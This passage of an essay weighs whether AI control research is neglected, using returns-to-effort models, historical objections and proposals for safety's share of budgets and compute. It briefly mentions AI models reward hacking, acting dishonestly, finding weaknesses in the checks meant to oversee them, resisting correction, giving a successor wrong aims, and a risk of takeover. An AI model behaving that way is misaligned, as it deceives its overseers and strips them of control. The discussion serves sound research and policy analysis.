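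- **Importance** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra person. People split it up because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

Neglectedness in this sense measures only how few people or dollars a problem has, so it isn't the same as neglect. Ageing plays a part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a handful of institutes work on its physical causes. But many scientists think the problem is very hard, and if they are right, a small effort may be appropriate. 80,000 Hours accepts that a lack of effort is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. A student who avoids control research because she would publish half as many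 papers has a bad reason in this sense, since her choice doesn't depend on whether the work would succeed. The survey respondents who thought the problem was unusually hard had a better reason.

The share of research devoted to a problem leaves out work on other subjects that also helps solve it. Most progress on ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research, and vision researchers have similarly helped with robustness and interpretability. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an online forum discussion, includes a rough model of such contributions. General AI research helps with safety, but it helps less as the field branches out, so a hard problem outside the field's main interests still needs its own researchers.

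### What one more researcher adds

To compare a tiny field with a larger one, somebody has to assume how quickly returns fall as people join. A common assumption is that every doubling of effort produces the same benefit:

V = k · ln R

Here *V* is the value of the work, *R* is the number of people doing it, and *k* is larger for problems that matter more or yield more easily to effort. One more person adds about k/R:

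with 6 people: k ÷ 6 ≈ 0.167k

with 620 people: k ÷ 620 ≈ 0.0016k

Bostrom's figure for 2014 is six researchers, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives 620 technical safety staff. On these numbers, an extra researcher in 2025 added about a hundredth of what one added in 2014. This exaggerates the fall, because most of the 620 don't work on control. If 100 of them did, an extra control researcher would add about a seventeenth as much as in 2014.

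Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, offers some evidence for the formula. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly constant while spending on research has grown exponentially, as the formula predicts if the total number of drugs measures progress. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. However, Cotton-Barratt also cites a study in which young fields followed a square root instead of a logarithm, at least when the measure was the number of first-rate contributors. Returns then fall much more slowly:

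| People already at work | Value of one more, if returns are logarithmic | Value of one more, if they follow a square root |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1/17 | 1/4 |
| 620 | 1/103 | 1/10 |
| 1,240 | 1/207 | 1/14 |

The logarithmic formula also provides a test for neglect. If an extra person would do more good on one problem than on another, people should move to the first until *k/R* is the same for both, so each problem should get effort in proportion to its *k*. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI safety still neglected?* argued that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risks, it should have ten times the resources, and it can be neglected even after growing a great deal. But nobody has measured *k* for the control problem, and the people who estimate it tend to be those who already think it is large.

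### Where the formula fails

One person working alone may achieve nothing, because an experiment on a large model needs people to run the chips as well as people to design the test. If a project needs five people, the fifth adds more than the other four did. The formula doesn't account for this, and it gives infinite value to the first researcher in an empty field. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* (2016) reports that university departments sometimes get more output per person as they grow and sometimes less, while countries tend to get more.

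Control could be an extreme case, because a safeguard that blocks all but one of a model's ways around it may be little better than no safeguard. Most of the benefit might then come only when the last way around is blocked, and the six hundredth researcher could matter as much as the sixth.

The formula also counts everyone equally, but 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person. Someone ten times as productive as the average safety researcher would add about k/62 to a field of 620 people.

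*k* also changes over time. When a typical AI system failed in 2014, it might have mislabelled a photograph, whereas models now lead a growing part of AI research. An extra researcher today would be worth as much as one in 2014 if *k* had risen about a hundredfold. A rise that large isn't absurd, because researchers can now experiment on general-purpose models that did not exist in 2014, which makes the problem more tractable as well as more urgent.

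Some work may be possible only on advanced models, which affects when people should do it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the summer of 2026, places a higher value on time late in AI development, because more capable models can help with alignment. In Gan's economic model, safety research does more good early, because what researchers learn protects against every later danger. Gan's main calculation assumes that this knowledge loses none of its usefulness as models become more capable. If a safeguard for this year's model fails on next year's, the case for starting early is weaker.

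### The objection that it was too early

In 2014 most critics of control research thought general AI was too far away. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, considered computer viruses and privacy disputes more serious. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought advanced AI would probably not be a significant concern for 20 to 40 years. He also saw few incentives to build a dangerous AI, whereas virus writers have obvious ones. Even so, he thought it would make sense for researchers to consider the question "at least a little bit", and he saw little focused discussion of it.

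In a 2014 blog post, Rodney Brooks blamed worry about general AI on people who confused real advances in one part of AI with the far larger job of building a machine with a will of its own. He pointed out that powered flight had existed for more than a century before anyone could get an aircraft to land on a branch as a bird does. He told everyone to relax, and thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

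In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), Vincent Conitzer of Duke University describes a talk Bostrom gave at the AAAI conference. Afterwards, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, got a sympathetic laugh by objecting that the talk contained no data, though he conceded that this was inherent in the problem. Conitzer thought people laughed because researchers who had lived through the AI winters had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. But he also noted that most of them had dismissed the line of work that led to deep learning, so their sense of what was far away was not very reliable.

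MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published in January 2015, replied that not knowing when something will happen is different from knowing it is far off. Brooks had cited an analysis of 95 predictions about human-level AI to show that everyone was guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote that analysis, found it odd that Brooks then made his own confident guess. In 1850 a well-informed person could reasonably have doubted that aeroplanes would arrive within sixty years, but had no grounds for saying they were centuries away.

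MIRI also argued that a safe general AI might take longer to build than an unsafe one. If general AI were 200 years away and a safe version 250, the long wait would not be reassuring. Yampolskiy (2021) makes the same two replies in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections. He adds that knowing a lot about computer vision doesn't make someone an expert on safety, just as knowing about cement doesn't qualify a person to decide where a building's emergency exits should go. He also accuses AI researchers of having a financial interest in playing down the risk. MIRI raised money to work on the problem, so it had an interest in the opposite conclusion.

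Russell replied that his argument about badly specified objectives did not depend on a machine becoming conscious or wicked. He later reversed Ng's comparison, saying that AI researchers were like people who planned to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what everyone would breathe.

A subtler version of the objection is that later researchers would do the important work better, once they could see what the danger looked like. GiveWell took this seriously in 2015. It answered that general AI might come sooner than expected, and that a mature research field takes years to build. In a 2013 survey, leading AI researchers had given a median 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024. Suppose that six people earn $100,000 a year each for ten years, and that their work has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster if human-level AI arrives in that time. (The salary and the 1% are invented.)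 The work pays for itself if the disaster would cost more than:

$6 million ÷ (0.10 × 0.01) = $6 billion

A single large hurricane can do more damage than that. But if someone thinks such early work has only a one in a million chance of helping, the disaster would have to be ten thousand times as costly to justify the work. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether early work could help at all.

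By 2026 the argument that the risk was far off had become much weaker. Brooks's thirty years run until 2044, but models can already do work that a lizard can't. Mitchell's forecast is harder to judge, because his period runs from 2034 to 2054 and no AI has yet permanently escaped human control. But he expected the risk not to be a significant concern before 2034, and more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a warning about it in 2026.

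The early research was not necessarily useful. Much of MIRI's work used formal logic and mathematics and had little to do with the models that companies later trained on ordinary text. The people involved may have mattered more than the results. Dario Amodei, one of GiveWell's two main advisers on the subject in 2015, went on to co-write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and now runs Anthropic. People still disagree about whether that has made the control problem easier to solve or made it arrive sooner.

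### Learning from real systems

Yann LeCun, who built up Facebook's AI research laboratory, doubts early work for a different reason. He signed the open letter of 2015, but thinks engineers make a technology safe by building and improving it. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and called for urgent work on controlling systems smarter than people, LeCun compared this to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on the safety of jet airliners, which nobody could have done before jet engines existed.

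His view has some historical support, since adversarial examples came from experiments on real networks, not from theory. But there are exceptions. MIRI points to cryptographers who began designing codes to withstand quantum computers long before anyone could build one able to break the old codes.

Aviation also became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. The AI Futures Project argues that this method fails when a single accident is irreversible. US rules allow an aircraft at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight, or less than one in a million over a month of nonstop flying. Under the example in the AI Futures Project's proposals, the risk of an irreversible AI takeover would average about 1% a month, even with strict regulation.

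LeCun's argument that safety research needs real systems is now also, to some extent, a reason to do more of it, because general-purpose models exist. LeCun himself doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, and would say that the relevant systems still don't exist.

### Commercial pressure

Perhaps companies will solve the control problem because nobody wants to buy an AI that disobeys. They already pay for training on human feedback, which makes their products better. Yampolskiy lists a stronger version of this view, in which safety is so easy that the problem will be solved automatically.

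Bengio, Hinton and colleagues disagree in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). Science published the short paper in May 2024, and its 25 co-authors include Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They write that bigger models are more reliable in some respects but no better, or even worse, in others, and that more capable models can find more weaknesses in the methods people use to check them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that dishonesty, reward hacking and a lack of robustness were still not fully solved in March 2026, and that models were far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require. These failures annoy paying customers, so if commercial pressure were enough, they ought to be among the first problems fixed.

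Companies have even less reason to prevent a failure that would mostly hurt other people. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion and the company responsible is worth $500 billion. Its shareholders can lose at most $500 billion, so on purely financial grounds they would count only a twentieth of the damage. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that security usually lags behind new capabilities because it costs money and adds nothing a customer can see.

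Competition makes this worse. According to Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the race between AI companies a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that slowing down alone would not stop the others, and that it may be safer than they are, so it keeps racing even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

### Present harms

Other critics agree that safety needs more people but would rather they worked on discrimination, misinformation and the harm that chatbots do to their users. Counts of papers partly support this view. Ethics papers outnumbered safety papers in Silva's sample, but the companies published very little on misinformation or medical uses.

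Such comparisons are easy to manipulate. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, just as fighting malaria looks better than "global health". It would be unfair to compare the few people who work on AI control with everyone who studies any present harm, or the few who study chatbot addiction with all safety researchers.

The answer also depends on how much weight people give to future generations. 80,000 Hours gives them a great deal of weight, which makes *k* for the control problem enormous, and it acknowledges that its estimates of importance are very sensitive to such judgements. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely in their lifetime, could reasonably prioritize fixing a biased hiring program.

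Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between addressing present and future harms, because the two often have similar causes and solutions. For example, a model that tells a doctor what she wants to hear can hurt a patient today, and the same fault would make it useless for checking a more capable model's work. The overlap is only partial, though, since auditing a hiring program could benefit thousands of applicants without helping anyone learn how to correct an AI that resists correction.

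### Proposals for a proper share

At a scientific meeting in February 2016, there was a call to spend 10% of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society. Prospect predicted that researchers would not welcome this when money was tight. The best-known figure since then comes from Bengio and colleagues, who asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

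They justified the fraction only by writing "given the stakes" and noting that a third would be comparable to what the same organisations spend on capabilities. They did not estimate how much danger a third would remove, or explain why a fifth would be too little. There is no particular reason to expect the cost of solving a problem to match the cost of creating it. The third would also pay for work on bias and on defences against misuse, so companies could meet the target and still do little control research.

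Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated a figure instead. If *s* is the share of national income that a country should spend on reducing the risk, then:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thought 0.01 a cautious guess. For the risk he took a 1% chance of extinction over two decades. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. This gives:

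0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The answer is therefore a little under 2% of national income, without counting future generations. Jones's fuller model gives 15.8% with its standard assumptions. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the average was slightly more than 8%. In about a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

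The effectiveness figure is the weakest part of the model. The standard version assumes that spending a year's national income would remove half of the risk that money can remove, and nobody has any data on this. There is also a practical limit on spending, since even 1% of US national income is more than $310 billion a year, or $500 million for each of the 620 technical safety staff. Jones's figure covers every way of reducing the danger, including defences against engineered viruses, so only part of it would go to control research. Still, Jones makes his assumptions explicit, so anyone who disagrees can change a number and see how the result changes.

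The AI Futures Project's figure is a share of computing power. In its example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. This is much stricter than a requirement of a third of the research budget, because safety would get five sixths of the compute not used to serve customers.

Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project suggests that they instead check whether a company has published the results of everything it ran on its safety compute, along with most of the code. The company could still use those chips to improve its products, but its competitors would get the improvements free. The required share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies found a way to cheat. However, a company might keep its best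 methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models.

A larger share may also achieve less than its size suggests. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Starting from 5%, the speed of learning is then:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

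Doubling the share to 10% makes learning about 21% faster, and raising the share to 25% makes learning about 62% faster. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, but any rule with strongly diminishing returns would give a similar result.

The AI Futures Project has doubts about fixed shares. A constant limit on capabilities research gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is worth less. It also doesn't specify what a company should do on catching a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims. The company should then stop using that model, whatever its safety budget. The group would prefer a limit on risk, with outside assessors judging each company's plans, though it admits that companies would press the assessors for favourable verdicts.

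In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what point. Only after passing that point would a company have incentives to move resources out of the dangerous work and into either safety research or spreading useful applications of AI. A company could comply by choosing applications, without doing any more control research.
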